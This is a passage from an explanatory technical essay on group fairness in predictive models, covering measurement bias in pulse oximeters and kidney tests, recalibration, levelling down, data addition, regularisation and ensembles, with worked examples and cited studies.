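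A new measurement, cystatin C, looks more promising. The level of this blood protein depends less on muscle mass than the level of creatinine does. In Yan and colleagues' analysis, equations based on cystatin C alone had an average bias of 0.5 or less in both groups. Inker and colleagues found that combining it with creatinine improved accuracy and reduced the differences between groups. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black than for white participants in an English cohort of people with moderate kidney disease, but found no evidence of such a difference for any equation that included cystatin C.

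### Pulse oximeters

Regulators judge pulse oximeters mainly by their root mean square error, which the industry calls Arms:

**Arms = √[(mean error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²].**

Two devices can have the same Arms even if one has a larger mean error and the other has more scatter, as with the two essay groups. A device can also meet a limit on Arms while reading too high for people with dark skin if most test subjects have light skin. US guidance from 2013 asked for studies of at least ten people, and according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, only two of them had to have dark skin.

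The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft replacement, asks for at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. It keeps a limit on total error and adds separate limits on differences in mean error:

| Measure | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| Arms over all participants | Below 3 percentage points |
| Largest difference in mean error between skin-tone groups, true oxygen level 70 to 85% | Below 3.5 points |
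| The same difference, true oxygen level above 85% | Below 1.5 points |

The same limits on mean error apply to a second comparison, in which an instrument measures skin colour where the sensor touches the skin. Manufacturers should show statistically that a device meets all the limits, so a favourable average from a small sample isn't enough. The guidance is not yet in force. Finishing it is only a second-tier priority for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

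The draft has no separate limit on scatter for each skin tone. Suppose a device has no mean error in any group, but its standard deviation is 4 points for the quarter of participants with the darkest skin and 2 points for everyone else. Its Arms is then 4 for the people with the darkest skin, but its overall Arms is √(0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 4), or about 2.6, which is below the limit.

Limits on mean error are still an improvement, because a small shift in mean error can affect decisions near a cutoff more than it affects Arms. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the standard deviation was 5.0 points for both Black and white patients, while the mean error was 4.3 for Black patients and 3.5 for white patients. Arms was therefore about 6.6 and 6.1, a difference of 8%. But the readings missed low blood oxygen in 9.6% of cases for Black patients and 5.8%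 for white patients. The shift may not explain all of this gap, since the patients' true oxygen levels could also have differed.

Home monitoring depends on such cutoffs. Martin and colleagues tested devices used in an English scheme that told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Higher readings on darker skin meant more missed cases of low oxygen but fewer false alarms. Lowering every reading by the same amount would reverse both effects, so whether a correction is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary hospital visit.

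Scatter also makes it harder for doctors to correct for a device's errors when they monitor a patient over time. If a device always reads 3 points too high for someone, a single blood test reveals the error and the doctor can allow for it afterwards, but the test is less useful if the error changes from one reading to the next. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found both a larger bias and worse precision for Black patients in US veterans' hospitals. When an earlier oximeter reading had agreed well with a blood test, a later normal reading was fairly reassuring for white patients but less so for Black patients.

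The size of the problem also varies between devices. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* found that one manufacturer's device had a significant difference in bias of only 0.28 points, at oxygen levels between 70 and 80%, and no significant difference in precision or Arms. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that most hospital studies pool devices from several manufacturers. Pooling can also distort the split between bias and variance. If one device reads 2 points too high and another 2 points too low, and a hospital uses them equally often, the pooled mean error is zero and the difference between the devices adds 4 to the variance. The pooled data then make biases that each maker could correct look like scatter.

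### Is an arbitrary error a wrong in itself?

People have an obvious complaint against a biased model that marks them down for no good reason. It is less clear whether they have one when chance decides their result. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that, outside special circumstances, an arbitrary decision does not wrong the person it affects. An employer who rejects a good applicant on a meaningless pattern in the data has made a mistake, but few people have a right to a particular job or to a well-reasoned decision about it.

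Creel and Hellman are concerned about scale. When many employers use the same model, or different models trained on the same data, one arbitrary pattern can exclude a person from many opportunities. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If five employers use independent models with this error rate, a qualified applicant has a 0.2% chance of being rejected by all five. If they share one model that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, the chance is 30%. The expected number of rejections per qualified applicant is 1.5 either way, but with the shared model, all the rejections fall on the same 30% of applicants.

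Others think arbitrary treatment is unfair even in a single case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that it is unjust for similar offenders to get very different sentences because they appeared before different judges, even if the average sentence is right. Debelak similarly considers erratic essay scores a fairness violation. On this view, decision-makers should treat like cases alike, and an error in one person's favour does not compensate someone else for an error against them.

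Lotteries are the best argument against a general right to non-arbitrary decisions. If ten equally good candidates apply for one job, nine must lose for reasons unrelated to merit, and drawing lots seems fair. Scientific conferences unintentionally come close to such a lottery. Arbuzov recounts that when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

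However, prediction errors differ from a lottery among equals because the candidates are not equally qualified. In the hiring example, the noisy scores lead the employer to reject 31% of group A's candidates with a true quality of 2.5 and accept 16% of those with a true quality of 1. A strong candidate can reasonably object to being rejected this way if the employer could easily have reduced the noise, for instance with a second interview. The objection is stronger against a court or a public agency, which people cannot avoid and which owes them reasons. Creel and Hellman's exception for special circumstances could cover such cases.

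Some kinds of variance are more arbitrary than others. Outcome noise alone gives people little reason to complain, because the model treats everyone with the same features alike and nobody could have predicted better from those features. Answer variance is close to a lottery, since the same person might get a different result a minute later. Training variance fits Creel and Hellman's worry best. When someone's self-consistency is near 0.5, the draw of the training sample settled their result about as randomly as a single coin toss, and every user of the deployed model then repeats that result.

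Their argument may also apply to groups more often than it first appears, because a group with few cases in one data set probably has few in others, so its members may get unreliable predictions from lenders, employers and insurers. Creel and Hellman favour breaking up such patterns, for example by adding randomness so that the same people don't lose every time. Randomness spreads the exclusions over more people, but in the example with five employers, qualified applicants would still face 1.5 wrongful rejections on average.

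## Correcting systematic error for a group

A group's systematic error can be a uniform shift, which one added constant removes, or local bias, which requires a change to the model or its features. An auditor can measure each by estimating corrections on half of the group's test cases and applying them to the other half. Suppose the mean squared error in that second half is 40. Adding a constant reduces it to 24, and adding a small model that predicts the residuals from the features reduces it to 15. The shift accounts for 16 of the original 40, and local bias for at least 9. The remaining 15 may be outcome noise or local bias that the small model missed.

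### Adding a constant

To remove a shift, the builders subtract the group's mean error from every prediction for that group. Because they have to estimate the mean error from a sample, the correction adds some error of its own. If the true mean error is m, the spread of errors is s² and the sample has n people, then

**expected reduction in squared error = m² − s²/n.**

In essay group A, the mean error is −4 and the variance of the errors is 9. Correcting for a mean error estimated from only 25 graded essays removes the squared bias of 16 but adds 9/25 = 0.36 in estimation error, so the expected squared error falls by 15.64. If the mean error were −0.5, the correction would remove 0.25 and add 0.36, raising the expected squared error by 0.11.

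Predicted probabilities need to be corrected on a different scale, because subtracting the mean error can make them negative. Suppose a model gives half of a group a 10% risk of death and the other half 40%, but only 10% of the whole group die. The mean error is +0.15, and subtracting it would give the first half a risk of −5%. The builders can instead add a constant to the log-odds, as the intercept of a logistic regression does. Subtracting 1.2 from the log-odds multiplies everyone's odds by about 0.3 and gives risks of about 3% and 17%, which average 10%.

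Group recalibration can also change the slope. Suppose a model predicts marks of 50, 60 and 70 for three equally large sets of pupils, but human graders give them 56, 62 and 68 on average. Adding 2 marks to every prediction removes the mean error for the whole group but leaves average errors of −4, 0 and +4 in the three sets. The formula 26 + 0.6 × prediction matches the human average in each set. Recalibration can't correct for differences in expected marks among pupils with the same predicted mark, because it gives them all the same corrected mark.

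### What a group correction requires

To correct a group's systematic error, the user of the model must know each person's group when making the decision. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, notes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, for example because people decline to provide it. Wrong labels also weaken a correction. If the two essay groups are equally large and 10% of the labels in each are wrong, the estimated corrections are +3.6 and +0.4 marks instead of +4 and 0. Group A's mean squared error then falls from 25 to about 10.4 instead of 9, and group B's rises from 25 to about 26.4.

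The error must also be stable. A correction can become wrong after the builders retrain the model or the people who use it change, so the builders need to check it regularly. The recorded outcomes must be trustworthy, since recalibrating to records that miss half of a group's illnesses builds that undercount into the predictions.

Organisations that buy a model from a vendor may only be able to correct it by adjusting its output. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested such adjustments on a vendor's system for identifying students who need support. Two methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. The rates of positive predictions happened to fit that assumption for age and gender, but not for residency, where the methods favoured the wrong group. Another method set thresholds that moved every group's rate of positive predictions towards 50%, which would have flagged about half of all students.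 A correction based on each group's signed mean error doesn't require a guess about which group is disadvantaged or an arbitrary target rate.

Even an accurate correction may be illegal, depending on the country, the group and the decision. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Adding 4 marks to one ethnic group's scores would appear to break that rule even if it only undid an error. US lending rules also bar creditors from scoring applicants by race or sex, though they allow some uses of age. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums. But in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a reoffending score that included sex as a factor, because this made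 the score more accurate.

### Repairing local bias

If the law or missing labels rule out a group correction, the builders can look for a feature that explains the error. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and human graders give essays on one topic 5 marks less than their text would suggest. 80% of group A but only 20% of group B choose that topic. A model that uses neither topic nor group predicts 2.5 marks less than the text would suggest for every essay. On average, its predictions are 1.5 marks too high for group A and 1.5 marks too low for group B.

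Subtracting 1.5 marks from every prediction in group A removes the group's mean error but makes the predictions worse for a fifth of its pupils. These pupils wrote on the other topic, and their predictions go from 2.5 marks too low to 4 marks too low. Adding the topic as a feature removes the error for everyone and needs no group labels.

In other cases the model has the right feature but gives it the wrong weight. Suppose 100 extra words raise the human mark by 2 in group A and by 6 in group B. The groups are equally large, and essay length has a standard deviation of 100 words in both. A linear model that ignores group membership adds 4 marks per 100 words for everyone. The mean error is zero in both groups, but local bias adds 4 to each group's mean squared error. An interaction term, which lets the effect of length depend on the group, removes this bias. Flexible models such as random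 forests can learn interactions without an explicit term, but only among their input features.

Training a separate model for each group amounts to adding an interaction between the group and every feature, but each model learns from fewer people. Suppose the outcome noise is 100 and each group has n training essays. A separately estimated slope adds about 100/n to a group's error, compared with 50/n for a shared one. If the separate slope removes a local bias of 4, it reduces the group's error once n exceeds about 12. But if the model has 50 uncorrelated features, and each group's slopes differ from the shared ones by only 0.1 per standard deviation, the local bias is 0.5 and the extra variance is 2,500/n, so separate models reduce error only with over 5,000 essays per group.

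Experiments suggest that separate models often hurt performance more than they help it, as Chen, Johansson and Sontag found with the census data. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary classifier on seven image data sets. Separate classifiers improved performance for both groups on only one data set and reduced it for both on three.

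### More data can reduce bias

Chen, Johansson and Sontag's rule is to use a more flexible model to reduce bias and more data to reduce variance. This is a reasonable first guess, but *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play* (Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case that shows how it can fail.

They use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared errors. The penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, which makes them less sensitive to the training sample. In this case the only feature is group membership, so each group has one coefficient. If a group has n training cases, a true average of θ and an outcome noise of σ², the estimate is the sum of its outcomes divided by n + λ. On average this equals θ × n/(n + λ), so

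**squared bias = (λθ)²/(n + λ)², and variance = σ²n/(n + λ)².**

With θ = 2, λ = 10 and σ² = 4, the results are:

| Training cases in the group | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.076 |

Going from 10 to 90 cases lowers squared bias by 0.96 and variance by only 0.064, so nearly all the benefit comes from lower bias. Going from 1 case to 10 raises the variance, because with very little data the penalty keeps the estimate near zero whatever the sample contains.

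A better model would also reduce the error, without new data. With 10 cases, reducing λ from 10 to 1, the best value for this group, lowers the sum of squared bias and variance from 1.10 to about 0.36. The squared bias falls to 0.03, and the variance rises to 0.33.

More data removes the bias here because the penalty stays fixed while the sum of squared errors grows. Some software averages the squared errors instead of summing them, which is equivalent to increasing λ in proportion to n. If λ always equals n, the squared bias stays at 1.0 however many cases the builders collect. More data also doesn't remove bias caused by a wrong assumption, such as a single slope for two groups with different slopes. Before paying for data, the builders should retune the penalty and check whether the group's mean error shrinks as the training set grows.

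### One pooled model or two separate ones

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) works out when training one model on both groups widens the gap in prediction error between them. The analysis assumes that outcomes are linear in the features plus noise, and that each group has its own true coefficients, feature variances and noise level. It covers ridge regression, including a version that first compresses the features into m random combinations, where m is a simplified representation of a neural network's size. The formulas apply when the numbers of cases, features and parameters are all large.

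They compare the gap in error between groups under a pooled model with the gap between two separate models, each tested on its own group. They call a larger gap under the pooled model "bias amplification", using "bias" to mean the gap rather than systematic error. Their measure of error excludes outcome noise, so it consists of squared systematic error and variance.

With separate models, a group's variance depends only on the noise in its own training outcomes. With a pooled model, it combines the effects of noise in both groups, so unreliable outcomes in one group can make predictions less stable for the other. The pooled model's bias for a group depends on the penalty, the model's size and the group's own features and coefficients. It also depends on the difference between the groups' true coefficients, because the pooled model fits one set of coefficients to both groups.

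Pooling can narrow the gap between groups when their true coefficients are the same but their noise differs. Suppose each group has 1,000 training cases and ten features with the same distribution, and the noise variance is 1 in one group and 5 in the other. In ordinary regression without a penalty, the separate models have variances of about 0.01 and 0.05. The pooled model has 2,000 cases with an average noise variance of 3, so its variance is about 0.015 in both groups. The gap in variance disappears, but the group with cleaner data does slightly worse than it did with its own model.

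Subramonian and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they trained neural networks on images of handwritten digits, randomly coloured red or green. They gave the wrong label to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. The gap between colours was much larger with a separate model for each colour than with one pooled model.

Pooling can also widen the gap, depending on the model's size, even if the groups are equally large and neither has a misleading correlation that the other lacks. When a model has just enough parameters to fit every training case, it also fits the noise, and its predictions become very unstable. With 10,000 cases split equally between the groups and more features than cases, the gap between separate models peaks at about 5,000 parameters and the pooled gap at about 10,000. Pooling therefore narrows the gap at the smaller size and widens it at the larger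 one. Larger models don't always close the gap. If some features vary only in the minority group, its error can remain higher however large the model gets.

This comparison depends on the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the pooled and separate gaps are about equal. In the cases that Subramonian and colleagues tested, weakening the penalty generally made the pooled gap larger than the separate gap if the model had more parameters than training cases, and smaller if it had fewer. When the numbers of parameters and training cases were close, the pooled gap was first smaller and then larger than the separate gap as the penalty weakened, so an intermediate penalty may work best. Longer training has roughly the same effect as a weaker penalty. Subramonian and colleagues suggest choosing a penalty that balances overall error on validation data against amplification.

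The ratio of the two gaps is a risky target on its own. If separate models have errors of 0.2 and 0.6 and a pooled model has errors of 0.9 and 1.0, pooling cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 but increases the error for both groups. The theory also assumes roughly normal data, doesn't cover missing features, and requires estimates of each group's noise and feature variances, which are hard to get for a small group. It is more useful for deciding which penalties and model sizes to test than for predicting a particular model's gap.

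### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* reports that fairness methods did even worse, harming predictions for both groups. The classifiers recognised attributes such as eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, and the groups were people labelled male and everyone else. The table averages the results over 13 attributes. The true positive rate is the share of photographs with an attribute in which the classifier finds it.

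| Method | Accuracy, better / worse group | True positive rate, better / worse group | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.5% / 90.1% | 73.9% / 61.3% | 12.5 points |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.4% / 87.9% | 56.1% / 52.3% | 3.8 points |
| Ordinary classifier, FairMixup's setup | 93.9% / 91.4% | 80.9% / 72.9% | 8.0 points |
| FairMixup | 90.4% / 86.4% | 47.9% / 44.3% | 3.6 points |
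| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 94.4% / 90.4% | 74.1% / 59.8% | 14.3 points |

The penalty cut the gap by more than two thirds, but the classifier then missed more attributes in both groups. FairMixup, which interpolates between the groups' images during training, had a similar effect. Someone who saw only the gaps would prefer both methods to the ordinary classifiers.

According to the paper, large image classifiers make almost no mistakes on their training data, so a penalty that compares the groups' training errors has almost nothing to correct. The errors appear on new images, and the paper attributes them to variance. But a model that fits its training data perfectly can still have bias in the sense used here. If most retrained classifiers make the same mistake on a new photograph, that mistake is bias, and it can't be detected from training error. The experiments support the warning about penalties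 better than the claim that the whole gap is variance.

The proposed remedy, g-SMOTE, uses an image generator to create new training photographs that blend existing ones with the same attribute. The adaptive version creates more of them for whichever group the model currently does worst on in held-out data. It raised the worse group's accuracy by only 0.2 points and widened the gap in true positive rates. In a separate comparison, RandAugment, an older method that randomly distorts training images, raised the worse group's accuracy by one point, and adding g-SMOTE raised it by less than 0.2 points more.

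Tan and colleagues later confirmed much of this on their seven data sets. Penalizing the gap between groups reduced performance for both groups on five. By their count, RandAugment improved performance for both groups on all seven, although the average gap widened on five. A builder who considered only the gap would therefore reject RandAugment, even though it most reliably helped both groups.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on 32 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income or creditworthiness, and found that the methods mostly redistribute favourable decisions. The share of people selected rose significantly for the disadvantaged group in 64% of cases and fell for the advantaged group in 52%. However, the paper counts more selections as a benefit even when they are mistaken, and the disadvantaged group's false positive rate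 rose in 61% of cases, so the results don't show that predictions became more accurate for that group.

Tomar also found levelling down in tabular data, using US census tasks. One method, which set separate thresholds for each group to equalise true positive and false positive rates, reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. This happened partly because every group must be able to achieve the common rates. If a model can find 80% of true cases in one group but only 60% in another at the same false positive rate, equalising the rates means finding at most 60% in both. A limit of one percentage point on lost accuracy would have ruled out the method in over 98% of the cases where it narrowed a gap.

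Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain advertisements so that their audiences would better match the eligible population. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the change improved results on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement did not prohibit such a reduction.

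Several remedies set a minimum for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets builders require a true positive rate of, for example, at least 70% in every group. Lowering a group's threshold can meet this requirement, but it also produces more false positives and doesn't improve the underlying scores. *Software Fairness Dilemma* applied a fairness method only to the disadvantaged group, which left the other group's decisions unchanged. The overall selection rate was about 0.01 higher than when the same method was applied to everyone. This approach requires group labels at decision time, which raises legal problems, and it works only if the number of places can grow.

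*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends reporting average performance and each group's performance alongside any gap between groups. Tan and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a repair as harmless only if no group's error is higher than under the ordinary model.

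## Reducing variance for a group

If retraining shows that a group's predictions depend heavily on who was in the training sample, the builders can collect more cases from the group, regularise the model more strongly, average several models, or let a person decide the cases on which retrained models disagree. None of these reduces outcome noise, so a wide spread of errors alone is not a reason to use them.

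### Collecting more cases from the group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve of Chen, Johansson and Sontag so that a group benefits from other people's data as well as its own:

**error for group g = a_g × n_g^(−p) + b_g × n^(−q) + δ_g.**

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group, n is the total number and δ_g is the floor. The constant a_g sets the size of the part of the error that falls as n_g grows, and b_g sets the size of the part that falls as n grows. If n is fixed and p is the same for every group, the average error over the population is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g × a_g)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population.

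Suppose a small group makes up 10% of the population, the builders can collect 1,000 cases, p is 1, and a_g is 100 for both groups. The table leaves out the terms that don't depend on the split.

| Cases from small / large group | Error, small group | Error, large group | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 250 / 750 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

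The best split gives the small group 2.5 times its share of the population, because 150 extra cases help a group of 100 much more than a group of 900.

The constants are hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted the curves to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, then chose the mix of new reviews that should minimise the larger of the two genres' errors. On average, this worked better than using equal numbers or population proportions. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%. Moderate oversampling of a small group is probably safer than following the fitted optimum, since overall error changed little across the middle range of splits in all five of their data sets.

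Giving existing cases more weight is cheaper than collecting new ones, but it adds no information and can raise the variance. Suppose a dataset has 100 cases from one group and 900 from another, and the model's builders weight each case in the first group by nine so that both groups count equally. The model then estimates what the groups have in common only as precisely as it would from 360 equally weighted cases, rather than 1,000. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting had little effect on random forests and increased the error on book reviews. Weighting helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data.

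Training on more cases from a group doesn't always improve predictions for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already learned a task, using data sets of a fixed size and varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the extra data came only from older patients or included none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the extra data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity nor a model's poor initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether the group would benefit from a larger share.

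A better predictor was the distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, comparing cases with the same outcome. If the representations overlap, the model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by imaging view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. Builders can measure this distance before they pay for data. However, the experiments mostly reallocated a fixed number of cases, so they provide less evidence about the effect of enlarging the data set.

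If the task is harder for one group, that group may need more than half of the data. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Training on 80% men, rather than equal numbers of men and women, reduced the gap in accuracy by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy.

### Adding data from another source

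When a hospital has no more patient records of its own to add, it can borrow records from another hospital, which reduces variance but may add bias. Suppose it wants to predict the average outcome for a group in which outcomes have a variance of 100. With 100 patients of its own, the expected squared error of the average is 1. Adding 900 patients from a hospital where the true average is higher by d reduces the variance to 0.1 but adds a squared bias of (0.9d)². The expected squared error is then 0.30 if d is 0.5 and 3.34 if d is 2. Borrowing reduces the error only if d is below about 1.05.

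Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this trade-off in models that predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals improved the model's overall ranking of patients by risk, but accuracy for the worst-off ethnic group fell from 75% to 50%. For another hospital, the same strategy raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 58% to 83%.

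These swings may be mostly chance. According to the patient counts in Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, the first hospital's patients were 96% white. A test set of 400 would therefore include about seven Black patients and eight in the category "Other". With eight patients, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 50% means two more mistakes.

Tan, Shen and Chen used the same 12 hospitals and added 1,000 patients from one hospital to 1,000 from another. For Black patients, the best addition raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and the worst lowered it by 4.1. This range is probably too wide, because they identified the best and worst additions from the test results. In a second data set, adding emergency admissions to the training data of a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients and raised it by 1.6 for white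 patients. But that data set has only 17 Black patients with urgent admissions, so 4.2 points amounts to less than one patient. These results are a good reason to test borrowed data on each group before using it, but they are weak evidence about which groups it harms.

Choosing a data source with many patients from the group, or with similar patients, did not reliably help. Accuracy tended to improve when the new data brought the share of positive predictions closer to the group's actual share of positives, which suggests that much of the harm came from bias. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because the gap between the two shares can't exceed the error rate.

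Tan, Shen and Chen recommend choosing data carefully and recalibrating, and write that this combination also improves the worst outcomes. Their averages show that improvement only for white patients. After recalibration on 200 patients, the worst data addition lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for Black patients and 13.0 for "Other", compared with 4.1 and 3.4 without recalibration.

### Stronger regularisation

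Penalties such as the one in the earlier ridge regression are called regularisation. Suppose a coefficient measures how far a group's average outcome differs from everyone else's. The true difference is 2, the noise variance of the outcome is 100 and the group has ten training cases. Without a penalty, the coefficient's variance is 10 and its bias is zero. With a penalty of λ = 25, the best value here, the variance is 0.82 and the squared bias is 2.04, so their total falls from 10 to 2.86.

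That is a large improvement, but the model now underestimates the difference by 1.43 on average. Estimating this shortfall from the same ten cases and adding it back would restore most of the variance. For a group with 1,000 cases and the same true difference, the same penalty would produce a squared bias of only 0.002, so nearly all of the bias is in the predictions for small groups. Regularisation can also favour performance on the majority group, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

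Builders usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest overall error, which depends mostly on the largest group. They should also check each group's error on held-out data at several penalties. If the best penalty differs a lot between groups, they can penalise each group's coefficients separately.

### Averaging several models

The variance of an average of M predictions is the sum of their M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M². If each prediction has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, this gives the same formula as for the average of pupils' correlated errors:

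**variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].**

With a training variance of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the returns diminish quickly:

| Number of models | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | 10 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.14 | 3 |

Going from one model to five removes 5.6, while going from five to fifty removes less than 1.3 more.

The predictions are correlated because all the models learn from the same data. If the models differ only in their random seeds, ρ is the share of the training variance that comes from the sample, and averaging can't remove that share. Training each model on a different resample doesn't solve this either, because all the resamples come from one original sample. An ensemble can therefore give nearly the same predictions each time it is retrained on one data set, but quite different ones when it is trained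 on another. For a language model's answer variance, ρ is zero.

A majority vote is less predictable than an average because it can worsen predictions for people whom most models get wrong. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) work out when a vote will not lower a group's recall (true positive rate). If the models make independent errors, it is enough for each model to find more than half of the group's true cases. To be 95% confident of this on a test set with 50 true cases, builders need a recall of about 66% on a validation set that also has 50.

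The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose every model finds the same third of a group's true cases, and each model has a 40% chance of finding any one of the remaining cases. The average recall is 60%, but a majority vote among many models finds only that third.

### Unequal gains from ensembles

Ensembles help a group more when the models disagree more about its members and the models' errors are not systematic. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that ensembling helped the weakest groups most. They trained up to 50 image classifiers with the same design and data but different random seeds, and compared the ten classes that a single model recognised worst with the ten it recognised best. For one type of network, an ensemble of 20 raised accuracy from 22.0% to 28.1% on the worst classes and from 86.2% to 87.4% on the best. Average accuracy levelled off after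 four or five models, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving.

Some of the gain for the worst classes may come from how Ko and colleagues selected them. If they used the same test images to pick the classes and to measure the gain, some classes were among the worst partly through bad luck, and another model would tend to do better on them anyway. In a separate experiment on celebrities' hair colour, the ensemble raised accuracy for blond men, a rare group in the training data, from 9.4% to 21.8%. It still misclassified nearly four in five of them, so most of that error was not variance that averaging could remove.

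In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 1,000 networks of five architectures and tested ensembles of ten on 15 combinations of a prediction task and a protected attribute. In twelve of these, the networks predicted age, gender or race from photographs of faces, and the other three used chest X-rays. With their main architecture, ensembles raised accuracy on every facial task, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points.

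They also measured the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people the model puts in the positive class. This gap widened by about one to two points in five of the twelve facial tasks and changed little in the others. When the ensemble predicted age on the FairFace data set, accuracy and the parity gap between men and women both rose by 0.022.

The parity gap widened because the ensemble made fewer false positive errors about women and so put fewer of them in the positive class. The wider gap therefore does not mean that predictions for women got worse. If the true rates differ between men and women, a more accurate model may have a wider parity gap. The gap in true positive rates also widened, by 0.017, because the ensemble found more of the true positives among men but no more among women. Rystrøm and colleagues consider this kind of gap less worrying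 because one group does better and no group does worse.

To explain the unequal gains, Schweighofer and colleagues measured how much averaging the models' predictions improved the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If two models give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the logarithm of their average is −0.36, while the average of their logarithms is −0.40. The difference here is 0.04, and it would be larger if the models disagreed more. Groups differed widely on this measure in tasks where they benefited unequally from averaging, and only slightly in tasks where they benefited equally.

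Schweighofer and colleagues then tested this explanation with images of shirts and T-shirts. For one group, each input showed the same picture twice. For the other, it showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment, so different models could learn to rely on different pictures. The models disagreed more about the second group, and ensembling noticeably improved results only for that group. When the researchers varied how much the second picture added, the benefits of ensembling became more unequal between the groups as disagreement grew.

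This also explains much of the conflict with Ko and colleagues, whose models' predictions differed most for the weakest groups. They also mostly defined groups by the class being predicted, and they measured accuracy rather than parity. Ensembles likewise narrowed the gap between men and women in experiments by Claucich and colleagues. On chest X-rays, however, the gap was smallest with three models, and adding more opened a gap in the other direction. An auditor who knows which group has more training variance can predict which group an ensemble is likely to help, unless the errors are mostly systematic.

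Schweighofer and colleagues narrow the gaps by giving each group its own threshold. They use validation data to find the most accurate thresholds that keep the gap below a chosen limit. This works better for ensembles because their probabilities are better calibrated. For a single network, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy, while an ensemble had a clear best value for each group. On FairFace, the correction brought the ensemble's gap back to that of an average single model without reducing accuracy. At a stricter limit of 0.05, the ensemble kept its accuracy but the single models lost some of theirs.

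Like the group corrections for bias, this method requires group labels for every decision. Rystrøm and colleagues add that it needs a large validation set, which small groups rarely have. Thresholds based on a few cases would themselves vary from sample to sample.

### Ensembles that abstain

An ensemble can also abstain from classifying people on whom its members disagree. Cooper and colleagues train models on bootstrap resamples of the data and calculate each new person's self-consistency. The ensemble returns the majority class if self-consistency is at least a chosen level κ, and abstains otherwise.

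The experiments generally use 101 models and a κ of 0.75. In a second version, each of the 101 models is itself an ensemble, which makes them agree more and reduces abstentions.

With random forests on the Adult income data, a single model had an average error of 17%. The basic version had an error of 8% on the people it classified and nearly 40% on those for whom it abstained. The second version abstained less often but had an error of 14%.

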